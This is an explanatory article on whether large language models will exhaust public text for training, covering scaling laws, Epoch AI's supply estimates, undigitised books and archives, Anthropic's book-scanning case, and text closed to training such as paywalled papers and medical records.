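# Will AI run out of useful text and need new data from experiments?

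## What does it mean to run out of text?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text one small piece at a time. They get most of their abilities from training on text that people had already written and digitized, including web pages, books, news, scientific papers and computer code. For most of the past decade, developers improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text. The training sets have grown much faster than people produce new text, so researchers have tried to work out when the supply will run out, how much that would matter, and what could replace it.

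"Running out" covers several quite different complaints in this debate. They are easier to tell apart with some idea of how training works.

### How a model learns from text

Before training starts, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are short words, parts of longer words and punctuation marks. A token averages about 0.8 English words, according to the rule of thumb in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing and AI. A novel of 100,000 words is therefore about 125,000 tokens.

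In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then looks up the token that does come next and calculates the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

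Nobody has to label the training text, because the correct answer to each prediction is the next token. Learning to predict that token also teaches a model facts as well as grammar. A model can only do well on the token after "The capital of Peru is" if its parameters somehow encode the fact that the capital is Lima. Rare facts and patterns turn up only in large samples of text, which is one reason training on more text has produced better models. Pablo Villalobos of Epoch AI estimated for Nature in December 2024 that the number of tokens in a training run had risen a hundredfold since 2020, from hundreds of billions to tens of trillions.

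### The Chinchilla law

Researchers estimate how much extra text helps by using scaling laws, formulas that they fit to many training runs and then use to predict the loss of a larger one. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published an early and influential set in 2020. They advised developers with ten times the computing power to make their models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice, and models grew past 500 billion parameters while most training sets stayed at around 300 billion tokens.

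Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different answer after training more than 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text. They fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants set by the fit. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would incur, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no model could be sure which dish the writer would name after "For lunch I had". A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size. B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training, since the model gets only a finite sample of text and a finite number of adjustments. Both terms shrink as N and D grow, but more and more slowly.

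The constants have had a bumpy history. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit without access to the original data. They recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart by converting the colour of each dot back into a loss, and found that the original constants did not match the dots. Hoffmann's team confirmed the cause, which was a fitting procedure that had stopped too early. The corrected version is:

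L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Gopher, a model from the AI company DeepMind, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. For those numbers, the corrected formula gives a size term of 0.050 and a data term of 0.132, so the shortage of text added far more to Gopher's predicted loss than any shortage of parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues then used the same amount of computing to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many, and 1.4 trillion training tokens, more than four times as many. Its size term is 0.081 and its data term is 0.075. The predicted total loss falls only from 2.00 to 1.97, but on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent correctly and Gopher 60.0 per cent.

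The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from the same trade-off. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so with a fixed amount of computing, a developer who doubles the number of parameters must halve the text. The split is best when 1 per cent more parameters would lower the loss as much as 1 per cent more text would, or αA/N^α = βB/D^β. For Gopher, the extra text would have helped nearly three times as much as the extra parameters, while the two effects are almost equal for Chinchilla, which used 20 tokens per parameter.

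Because α and β are close, the model and its training text must grow at about the same rate to stay in balance. A model ten times larger needs about ten times the text and a hundred times the computation. The worry about supply starts with this growth, since Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with one trillion parameters would need 21.2 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters would need 216 trillion.

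The best ratio is not always twenty, though. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla, and their results for anything larger are extrapolated. Besiroglu and colleagues point to later work in which better text lowered the best ratio. Estimates of the constants are also still changing. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) includes a new fit to the smaller Chinchilla runs with a data exponent of 0.44 to 0.46, depending on how the fit treats errors, compared with 0.37 in Besiroglu and colleagues' fit. With the new values, the ideal amount of text would grow somewhat more slowly than the size of the model.

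Developers have in any case moved a long way from the rule, in the direction that uses more text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the ratios for several well-known models:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | about 1 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
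| LLaMA-1 7B | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 143 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |

Training on twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but this rule doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects to answer millions of questions a day may prefer to overtrain, which means training a smaller model on far more text than the rule recommends, because the smaller model makes each answer cheaper.

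In this formula, running out of text means that D stops growing while computing power continues to grow. A developer can still push the size term towards zero by enlarging the model, but the data term stays the same. Halving the data term would take about 6.7 times as much text. The Chinchilla runs all used less than one full pass through the dataset, so the law in this form does not establish how much a second or third pass would add.

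### Who has said that text is running out

The best-known early warning came from Epoch AI. In an earlier paper also called *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) projected the growth of training sets and of the available text to estimate when training sets would become as large as the supply. Their estimate was "likely before 2026" for high-quality text and between 2030 and 2050 for lower-quality text. They counted text as high-quality if it had passed some filter for usefulness, such as peer review for a scientific paper, scrutiny by other editors for a Wikipedia article, or readers' upvotes for a web page.

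The predicted date for running out of text got more attention than the caveats. In their summary, *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), the researchers called their assumptions unrealistic, since they had supposed that trends would continue and that nobody would find a way to learn more from less data. They put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the scaling of AI models by 2040 at only about 20 per cent, based on a poll of some of their own team. In 2024 they moved their central estimate of when the text would be used up to 2028, partly because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be better training material than they had assumed.

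Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the idea the name "peak data" in December 2024, while accepting an award for a ten-year-old paper at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He argued that computing power keeps growing but "we have but one internet", and The Decoder reported that he compared training data to fossil fuel. According to the account in Low (2024), he said that existing data could still take AI further, and he named several things that might come after pretraining as people knew it: systems that act on their own, training data written by models, and more computing when a model answers.

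Running out of text means running out of text that has not yet been used for training. The fossil-fuel comparison is a little misleading because burning oil destroys it, whereas anyone can reuse a web page after a model has trained on it.

Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, went further a few weeks later. In an interview streamed on 8 January 2025, he said that AI training had exhausted "basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge" (TRT World) and that this "happened basically last year" (Fortune, 2025). He listed the entire internet, all books ever written and all interesting videos as used up (Nairametrics, 2025). Taken literally, his claim puts the end of the supply about four years before Epoch AI's central date.

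### Three claims in one phrase

Musk lists documents and videos, then draws a conclusion about everything that people know. Most people who discuss running out make a similar move from records to knowledge, which conflates three claims that need different evidence.

"Running out of text" can mean three things. The first is that training will have used all the suitable text there is. The second is that the answers to many questions aren't recorded anywhere, so no amount of reading will reveal them. The third is that text describes most tasks without recording how people carry them out.

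Suppose a company asks a language model to help it find a new battery material, such as a solid that lets lithium ions through quickly and could replace the flammable liquid in most of today's cells.

In this case, the quantity claim is that the developer has already trained the model on every usable paper, patent and textbook on batteries, and on all other text worth including, so there is no more text to add. In principle, counting can settle whether this is true.

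The content claim concerns the compound itself. Perhaps the best candidate is one that no chemist has ever made. Then nobody has measured how well it conducts, and the figure is not in the literature for a model to learn. This kind of gap has no place in the Chinchilla formula at all. The loss measures how well a model predicts text that exists, so a model could reach the ideal value E and still never have met the number that the company needs. (Whether a model could work the number out from related facts is a separate matter, and a contested one.)

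Text can also leave out practical knowledge. Suppose a chemist did make the compound and published a recipe that says to press the mixed powders into a pellet and heat it for twelve hours. The paper might leave out how finely she ground the powder, how she kept damp air away from it, and how she spotted a spoiled batch early by its colour. A second laboratory then follows the paper exactly and gets a useless grey lump. We can test whether a text leaves out this kind of knowledge by giving it to somebody and seeing whether they can do the job.

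Any of the three can hold without the other two. Training might have used all suitable text, but if that text includes measurements of every candidate compound and manuals thorough enough for a beginner to follow, the battery project has everything it needs. Publishers might instead open archives with ten times as much text as before, with every procedure described in full, but the archives won't contain the answer if nobody has made the compound yet. Or the archives might contain the compound, its conductivity and a recipe that only the person who wrote it can get to work.

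The amounts of text involved also differ greatly. If the company makes and measures the compound, the resulting paper might add 10,000 tokens to the world's text. That is less than a billionth of the training set of LLaMA-3 8B, too little to noticeably change the data term in the scaling law, but it could be decisive for the battery. A trillion tokens of new news stories and fan fiction might well lower the loss without helping the company at all.

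Epoch AI's forecasts cover only the quantity of text. Sutskever's talk was also mostly about quantity, although The Decoder suggested that his real concern was the knowledge that systems can extract from the data, because insights are harder to copy than files. In the same interview, Musk predicted that within three or four years AI would manage pretty much any cognitive task "that does not involve atoms", as Sherwood News reported. This suggests that he saw a limit in physical work, which includes making and testing a battery material.

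Yann LeCun has come closest to putting numbers on the case about practice. In a talk that Nature described, LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, calculated that a person would need 170,000 years to read the roughly ten trillion tokens used to train a modern language model, and that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data by looking at things. He concluded that training on language alone would never produce human-level AI. The comparison shows how little of what people take in becomes text. It is weaker evidence that a model needs the rest, because much of what a child sees is repetitive, and the total doesn't show how much of it goes into learning to grind a powder or pour a glass of water.

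## How much public text is there, and when will training have used it?

The best-known attempt to test the quantity claim by counting is still the June 2024 paper by Villalobos and colleagues. It estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public text, and its median date for training to have used them all is 2028. Both figures are easy to misread without knowing how the paper calculated them.

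### Counting the web

Nobody has a catalogue of the web, so the researchers used Google's index as a stand-in and estimated its size from word counts. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in a large sample of web text, and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The median estimate from 100 words, ranging from common to rare, was 250 billion pages, with a 95 per cent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The method is crude, because Google's interface for programmers reported about twice as many results as its ordinary search page for the same words, so using the ordinary page would have given about half the estimate.

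To get from pages to tokens, they turned to Common Crawl, a public archive of copied web pages. Its average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text once the code is gone, and a token takes up about four bytes:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Villalobos and colleagues repeatedly sampled each quantity from its range instead of multiplying the central values, and got a median of 510 trillion, with a 95 per cent interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl holds about 130 trillion. As an upper limit, they estimated that internet users have posted 3,100 trillion in total, including on social networks that search engines can't reach.

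Google's index and Common Crawl may both over-represent English. About 45 per cent of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, but one observatory of online languages estimates the share for the whole web at 20 per cent. If the observatory is right, there could be 2.25 times as much text as the researchers estimated.

New writing adds to the stock slowly. One estimate is based on an assumed growth rate of between 0 and 10 per cent a year. The evidence for this is mixed. The number of internet users rises by a few per cent a year, but Google's index has stayed about the same size for a decade, perhaps because old pages disappear as new ones arrive. Paying people to write more wouldn't help much. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, but their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

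### From raw text to usable text

A lot of web text is of little use for training, and there is no agreed measure of quality. Villalobos and colleagues called one dataset better than another if training on it produced a better model at a similar size. They then looked at how much text other teams had discarded. One team used ordinary filters to cut a part of Common Crawl to a fifth of its original size, and found that its models did best when trained on only half of what was left. Another team's filters removed much less. From results like these, Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers could use between 10 and 40 per cent of web text, after removing duplicates, without much loss. If they could use a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens, they would have about 100 trillion.

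The last adjustment is for repetition. A developer can put the same text through training several times, and each pass teaches the model something, though less and less (how much less is a question for a later section). Earlier experiments had suggested that repetition could be worth 3 to 15 times as much text at the most. The researchers capped the factor at 5, because the higher values would need far more passes than developers normally make. With a factor of three:

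510 trillion × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 300 trillion tokens

The 300 trillion estimate is therefore about 100 trillion distinct tokens, each counted roughly three times. Villalobos and colleagues gave the 300 trillion estimate a 90 per cent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

### The year of full use

To project demand, the researchers fitted a trend to about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. Training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year, and the largest had reached roughly 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, the largest would grow from 10 trillion to 300 trillion tokens in a little under four years, reaching that size in 2028. The researchers combined this trend with a projection based on the computing power that developers were likely to have, and got an 80 per cent interval of 2026 to 2032 for full use, meaning that a single training run uses a dataset as large as the whole stock.

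The computing projection is easy to check. Putting N = D/20 into the formula for training operations, C = 6ND, gives C = 0.3D². For 300 trillion tokens:

C = 0.3 × (3 × 10^14)² ≈ 2.7 × 10^28 operations

The paper's figure is 5 × 10^28. It differs because the paper's two curves cross nearer 400 trillion tokens, and 0.3 × (4 × 10^14)² is 4.8 × 10^28. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, a hundredth of the paper's figure. It also estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a hundredfold increase takes just under three years. Grok 4 came out in mid-2025, so this again points to 2028.

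The date is much more sensitive to the growth rate of training datasets than to the size of the stock. If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, ten times as much text would delay the date by only 2.6 years, and correcting the possible undercount of languages other than English would delay it by about eleven months.

The date when training will have used all public text also depends on how developers divide their computing between parameters and text. A developer that overtrains by five times, to 100 tokens per parameter, makes the model smaller to stay within the same computing budget, so data use rises only by the square root of five, or about 2.2 times. That is a little less than a year's growth in training sets, so the date moves from 2028 to 2027. Overtraining by 100 times takes ten times as much text for the same computing, or about 2.6 years of growth, which moves the date to 2025.

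| Overtraining | Tokens per parameter | Text needed with the same computing | Operations to use 300 trillion tokens | Year of full use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1× | 2.7 × 10^28 | 2028 |
| 5 times | 100 | 2.2× | 5.4 × 10^27 | 2027 |
| 100 times | 2,000 | 10× | 2.7 × 10^26 | 2025 |

The years come from Epoch AI, and the operations follow from the formula. Meta had already come close to the ratio in the last row with the smallest Llama 3 model. Epoch AI also built a simple economic model of a company that sells an AI's answers, in which demand rises with the AI's quality and falls with the price. Depending on how strongly customers reacted to quality and price, the most profitable choice ranged from almost no overtraining to overtraining by a factor of about 100.

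Developers overtrain their small models most, because overtraining a very large one costs too much. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 by only about 10 times. Still, by 2025 enough computing power existed for the last row. Training a model with 150 billion parameters on all 300 trillion tokens would have taken less computing than Grok 4's training did, but no developer has announced such a run.

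Progress wouldn't stop as soon as training had used all the public text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that enlarging models while keeping the amount of text fixed could improve them as much as increasing computing up to a hundredfold normally does, but would take 100 to 1,000 times more computing. They thought progress might continue this way, at a falling rate, for another three to six years.

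### Why the first forecast missed

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues forecast that training would use up the stock of high-quality text "likely before 2026". In 2024, they gave the date in that forecast as 2024 and explained why they no longer believed it.

The 2022 paper's forecast of demand was about right, but its estimate of supply was too low. It put the supply of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion in April 2024. The team had assumed that good training text was about half web pages and half books, papers and other curated writing, so the small amount of curated writing limited the total. Counting carefully filtered web pages as good text raised the estimate about fivefold, and allowing for training on the same text more than once raised it by another two to five times. Together they turn 10 trillion tokens into 100 to 250 trillion,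 close to the newer estimate.

The estimate grew between 2022 and 2024 because researchers changed their minds about which text was good enough and how many times a model could usefully train on it, not because they found more text. Both judgments could change again, in either direction, so the 300 trillion figure is also somewhat uncertain.

### Ten trillion or three hundred trillion?

People still cite the smaller number. Periodic Labs, a start-up building automated laboratories, presents text as a resource that AI has already used up. Datamation's *Periodic Labs Powers Up for 'Scientific AI Advances'*, an October 2025 article about the company, puts the supply of text on the internet at around 10 trillion tokens and says the leading models have exhausted it.

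Ten trillion tokens is much too low as a count of the text on the internet. Common Crawl alone holds thirteen times as much before filtering, and in 2023 the company Together.ai released an open training dataset of 30 trillion tokens. But 10 trillion matches Epoch AI's old estimate of the high-quality supply and is about the size of the largest training sets in early 2024. The claim makes more sense if "the internet" means the text that developers had collected and thought worth using by then.

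Epoch AI's figure is thirty times larger because it includes about ten times as much distinct text, most of it ordinary web pages that would pass a filter, and counts that text about three times to allow for repeated use. Periodic Labs' case for doing experiments doesn't really depend on the smaller figure, because it rests on the need for measurements that nobody has made.

### What developers have done since

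The forecast is more than two years old, so some of it can now be compared with real models. The table uses dataset sizes collected by Epoch AI up to August 2025. The 2026 entries are Inkling, the first model Thinking Machines Lab has trained from scratch, and the larger of two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its new series.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training data, in tokens |
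|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | September 2024 | 18 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Llama 4 | Meta | April 2025 | 30 trillion, including images |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 16 trillion |
| GLM 4.5 | Zhipu AI | August 2025 | 23 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 trillion |
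| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | July 2026 | 45 trillion, including images, audio and video |

Through early 2025, the largest training sets kept up with the forecast. Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens, and growth of 2.4 times a year gives 36 trillion a year later, the size of Qwen3's dataset. Another year of the same growth would have meant 86 trillion by April 2026. Even starting from the paper's round figure of 10 trillion in 2024, the prediction for 2026 is 58 trillion. The largest disclosed total is Inkling's 45 trillion, and not all of that is text.

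Epoch AI now gives a faster long-run growth rate for language datasets, 3.7-fold a year, and the disclosed sizes fall even further short of it. The largest figure in the table grew by only a quarter in the fifteen months between Qwen3 and Inkling. At that pace, a single training run wouldn't use 300 trillion tokens until the second half of the 2030s.

One entry in Epoch AI's own list of models would contradict this account. It gives 150 trillion training tokens for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and 23 trillion for a smaller model released the same day. The larger figure is unexplained and far higher than that of any other model on the list. If it is correct, one training run has already used the equivalent of half the stock.

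Researchers studying data shortages disagree on whether the shortage has begun. *When Data Is Scarce* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a fact, stating that good human text grows by about 3 per cent a year while pretraining datasets grow fourfold. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) only calls it likely. Both papers cite the 2024 Epoch AI paper for the trend, and neither includes a new count. Their experiments create a shortage by limiting models to at most a few billion distinct tokens, which is a good way to study how to cope with one but can't show that the web is running out of text.

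### What the laboratories keep to themselves

Anyone can download most of the models in the table, but the strongest closed models are missing. Epoch AI's list for 2025 has no models from Google or Anthropic, and only the two downloadable ones from OpenAI. Outsiders have to estimate how much text a closed model was trained on from guesses about the computing used, and their estimates can differ widely. Villalobos and colleagues inferred about 13 trillion tokens each for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, while Epoch AI's later list has 4.9 trillion for GPT-4.

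A published token total can't be compared with the stock of human writing without knowing how many of the tokens were distinct, how many were text, and how many came from other models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says the training data included public material, material acquired from third parties, and material that was "synthetically generated or augmented", but it gives no amounts. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about new models, found "almost nothing of interest" in the company's separate document about its data. Inkling's 45 trillion tokens could therefore include either more human writing than Qwen3's 36 trillion or much less.

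This secrecy makes it hard to say why the disclosed datasets are no longer growing quickly. Developers might be finding that the next 50 trillion tokens of web text aren't worth adding, which would mean the useful supply is smaller than Epoch AI thought. They might be using their computing power for other kinds of training. Or the largest datasets might belong to companies that no longer publish the size of their training data.

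Models have kept improving in the meantime. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, rose steadily up to September 2026. The gains didn't always come from more computing in training, since Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 had probably used less of it than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released a few months earlier. This progress counts against the idea that capabilities can only grow as fast as the supply of new human writing. It doesn't contradict the forecast of when training will have used the public text, because the median date is still two years away and the forecast made no prediction about test scores. In 2023, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated a 10 per cent chance that a lack of data would halt the scaling of AI systems.

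## How much writing is undigitised or closed to training?

Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens covers the public web, which leaves out a lot of writing. Most printed books have not been scanned. Most research papers, company files, hospital notes and private messages are digital, but developers can't access them.

### Counting the books

The usual starting point is Google's count of the world's books, published in August 2010, when it was trying to scan them all. *Books of the world, stand up and be counted!* (Taycher, 2010) put the total at 129,864,880. Google began with close to a billion catalogue records from more than 150 libraries and other providers. It grouped the records that seemed to describe the same book, then removed items that weren't books, including two million videos.

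If the average book has 100,000 words:

130 million books × 100,000 words ÷ 0.8 words per token ≈ 16 trillion tokens

The average may be higher. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) released the text of 983,004 public-domain volumes that Google had scanned for Harvard Library. They contain 242 billion tokens, or about 246,000 each. At that length, the world's books would contain 32 trillion tokens. A university library probably has more than its share of long scholarly volumes, so I would be surprised if the true figure were much higher.

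The number of books is also uncertain. Google counted every edition separately, including the hardcover and paperback of the same text, so there are fewer distinct texts than books. But it left out about 16 million bound volumes of periodicals and government documents, and publishers have released more books in the sixteen years since. In *How many books*, Weinberger (2010) thought nobody could ever settle the number, because any definition of a book is arbitrary.

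The books would add 16 to 32 trillion tokens, which is more than the 10 trillion that people sometimes quote for the whole internet but 16 to 32 per cent of the 100 trillion distinct tokens behind Epoch AI's estimate. At the growth rate Epoch AI assumed for training sets, they would delay the date of full use by only two to four months, even if no developer had already trained on any of them.

Google has scanned more than 40 million books, according to the newsletter Humane Ingenuity. If we assume the same book lengths, those scans hold 5 to 10 trillion tokens, leaving 11 to 22 trillion in books that Google hasn't scanned.

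### Newspapers, archives and small languages

The Boston Public Library has tens of millions of newspaper pages on microfilm and has digitized about three million. In September 2026, it released a newspaper dataset with Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative. According to *Historical newspapers dataset released* (English, 2026), the dataset covers 1,473,635 scanned pages and has over 16 billion tokens. That is about 11,000 tokens a page, so even 30 million pages would yield only about 330 billion tokens.

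Scanning a page doesn't guarantee usable text. The older software often garbled the library's newspapers so badly that the text was useful only for rough keyword searches. In a funeral notice from 1910, it turned the surname Prevost into "a eyo" and lost most of the clergyman's name. The new dataset comes from a program that splits each page into separate articles before extracting the text. Some of the gain from digitisation may therefore come from reprocessing old scans.

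Archives could hold more text than newspapers do. The US National Archives alone has over ten billion pages of paper records, most of them unscanned. At 500 tokens a page, that is 5 trillion tokens, although many pages are forms or handwriting. The book total already includes some theses, because Google counted even single-copy master's theses if they had a catalogue record.

For many languages, the world total is a poor measure of how much scanning could add. Harvard's collection includes volumes in more than 250 languages, and a few thousand books could greatly increase the digital text in one of the smaller ones while barely changing the total. But scanning can't help a language that people speak but hardly ever write.

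At least 60 per cent of Harvard's volumes date from 1820 to 1920. Books from that period can help a model learn about Victorian law, but they are not much use to a company looking for a lithium battery material.

### Anthropic's scanning project

*Order on Fair Use* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), issued in Bartz v. Anthropic, a lawsuit by three authors, is the best record of how an AI company obtains books. Anthropic first downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey wrote to a couple of large publishers about licences but let the talks lapse, and his team instead bought millions of print books, many of them used. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic's internal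 name for the effort was Project Panama, according to The Washington Post, as cited in Sataua's *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies* (2026).

Judge William Alsup ruled on 23 June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, the exception in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He ruled separately that scanning the paper books was also fair use. Anthropic had paid for each book and could keep or dispose of it as it liked. The digital file replaced the paper copy, took up less space and was searchable, and there was no evidence that anyone outside the company received it. Keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use, even if Anthropic later trained on some of them.

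Destroying the originals helped Anthropic's case because the number of copies didn't go up. But a company may not have to destroy a book to scan it legally, since Alsup relied on earlier cases in which the copier won even though the original survived.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. Dagens, summarizing a report by The Telegraph, says the settlement covers nearly half a million books, which works out to a little over $3,000 a book. A second-hand copy usually costs a tiny fraction of that, so the ruling on scanning gives developers a good reason to buy books and scan them. However, the ruling is one trial judge's decision, and other courts don't have to follow it. In the EU, by contrast, the law allows text mining under certain conditions unless the rights holder opts out, as Pala (2026) explains, and it is unclear how this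 applies to older books with no opt-out notice.

### The bulk orders of 2026

Since early 2026, second-hand booksellers in North America and Europe have received large orders for unrelated books from buyers they don't know. A Wall Street Journal report, republished by Mint as *AI’s need for content has put rare-book dealers in a bind*, describes customers called Red Sparrow Project and Green Parrot Project who ordered up to hundreds of books at a time and didn't haggle. One Brooklyn dealer roughly doubled his revenue by selling titles such as "Home Long-Term Oxygen Treatment in Italy". Jacobs's *AI firms are quietly buying and destroying millions of printed books* reports that Alibris, an online marketplace, confirmed on its forum that it had "a couple of new bulk buyers".

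Journalists and sellers have followed only a few of the books. For 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*, a seller hid a tracking device in an order of around 1,000 books. The device ended up at an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas, where employees said they cut off bindings and scanned books all day. Another seller told the Journal that she had tracked two books. One stopped at an industrial complex in Illinois, at an address matching a book-scanning company's. The other passed close to Amazon buildings in Las Vegas and ended up near a paper recycling plant in Mexicali, Mexico. An Amazon spokesman said the company buys books "to help develop and improve the products and services our customers use", which could include AI training as well as many other uses.

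The evidence about the other buyers is thinner:

- Booksellers named the Canadian company Zoom Books as the source of many European orders. It denies buying books for AI developers and told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that the purchases were part of its normal recycling and trading business.
- A company called 2077AI asked Dutch dealers to quote for 3,001 mostly academic titles and shipping to China. Its email didn't mention AI, and the dealer who showed it to Sataua had ignored it as spam. This was a request, and there is no sign that it led to a sale.
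- ISBNdb, which runs a database of book identification numbers, advertised bulk purchases of up to a million books for AI training. 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* presented this in July as a working business. Nine days later, as 404 Media also reported, ISBNdb took the page down and said that it had "never purchased, scanned, or sold a book" and had only been testing the market.

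Some booksellers think that AI companies are working through the entire list of ISBNs, the numbers printed on most books since about 1970. As evidence, FlowingData quotes reports that Amazon's staff scan the barcode before the contents and that one seller's large orders never included very rare books without an ISBN. This fits the theory, but scanning barcodes is also the easiest way to avoid buying the same book twice.

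The value of books as training data explains this buying better than a shortage of web text does. According to the court record, Anthropic had come to think that books were the most cost-effective route to a top model, and it particularly valued well-organized facts and good prose. A million books contain only 125 to 250 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the largest disclosed training sets, and Anthropic began collecting pirated books in 2021, when most training sets were a tiny fraction of the public stock of text. Old print is also attractive because no chatbot wrote it, and training repeatedly on models' output can make later models worse.

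Critics object to both the treatment of authors and the destruction of physical copies. Ed Newton-Rex, founder of the creators' rights group Fairly Trained, told The Telegraph that buying one copy shouldn't automatically give a company permission to build a commercial model from it. The author normally gets nothing from a second-hand sale. In August 2026, several advocacy groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission to decide whether destroying scanned books is unfair competition, since a company that scans and pulps the last copy leaves none for its rivals (Axios, *FTC urged to investigate AI firms for destroying books*, 2026). Anthropic says none of its programmes buy and destroy rare or antiquarian books.

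### Digitized but closed

A web page can stay online but be closed to training. Many sites have a file called robots.txt that lists which automated programs, or crawlers, may copy their pages. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, audited 14,000 sites whose pages appear in common training sets. In about a year, new robots.txt restrictions closed off roughly 5 per cent of the tokens in C4, a widely used set of filtered web pages, and at least 28 per cent of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 per cent of C4.

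The text counted in those percentages may still be in models' training data, because a robots.txt file is a request that a crawler can ignore, and it doesn't affect copies that developers made earlier. The restrictions matter most for new writing, especially news. They have probably tightened since, because Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025.

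Paywalled research is more useful than its size suggests. Madian Khabsa and Lee Giles estimated in 2014 that the web held at least 114 million scholarly documents in English, about a quarter of them free to read. If the rest average 10,000 tokens each, they total less than a trillion tokens, or under 1 per cent of the distinct usable web text. But a few hundred of those papers could be more useful to the battery company than any other text. Publishers can license them, and access is more a question of money than of privacy.

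Private messages are the one pool that could dwarf the public web. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in October 2020 that WhatsApp was delivering about 100 billion messages a day. Suppose each has ten tokens, which is only a guess:

100 billion messages × 10 tokens × 365 days ≈ 365 trillion tokens a year

WhatsApp alone would then produce more text in a year than Epoch AI's estimate of the whole usable public stock. Most of the messages would be about arranging when to meet. WhatsApp also encrypts messages so that the company itself can't read them, and people write them for friends or relatives.

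Medical records are a harder case because the potential benefit is greater. Xi Yang and colleagues (2022) trained a model called GatorTron on more than 82 billion words of clinical notes from the University of Florida's health system, after removing details that identified patients. That is about 100 billion tokens, so a hundred health systems that size would have about 10 trillion. The notes describe patients with several illnesses, drugs that had to be stopped and symptoms that nobody could explain, and much of this is never published in a journal.

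Removing names from medical records doesn't always protect patients, because a rare disease, a small town and a date of admission may be enough to identify someone. Models can also memorize text they are trained on. In Bartz v. Anthropic, the judge assumed for the sake of argument that Anthropic's models could recite books almost word for word. Reciting a novel is a copyright problem, but if a model recited a psychiatrist's notes, no payment afterwards would undo the harm. A hospital can reduce the risk by training a model on its own computers and controlling who uses it, but then the records improve only that hospital's model, not general-purpose ones.

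Companies face a similar choice with their design files, maintenance logs and laboratory notebooks. A battery maker's notebooks might list two hundred compounds that didn't work, and a competitor would want that list. The company can let a model search the notebooks privately, or sell access to them, but it has little reason to let a developer train a publicly available model on them.

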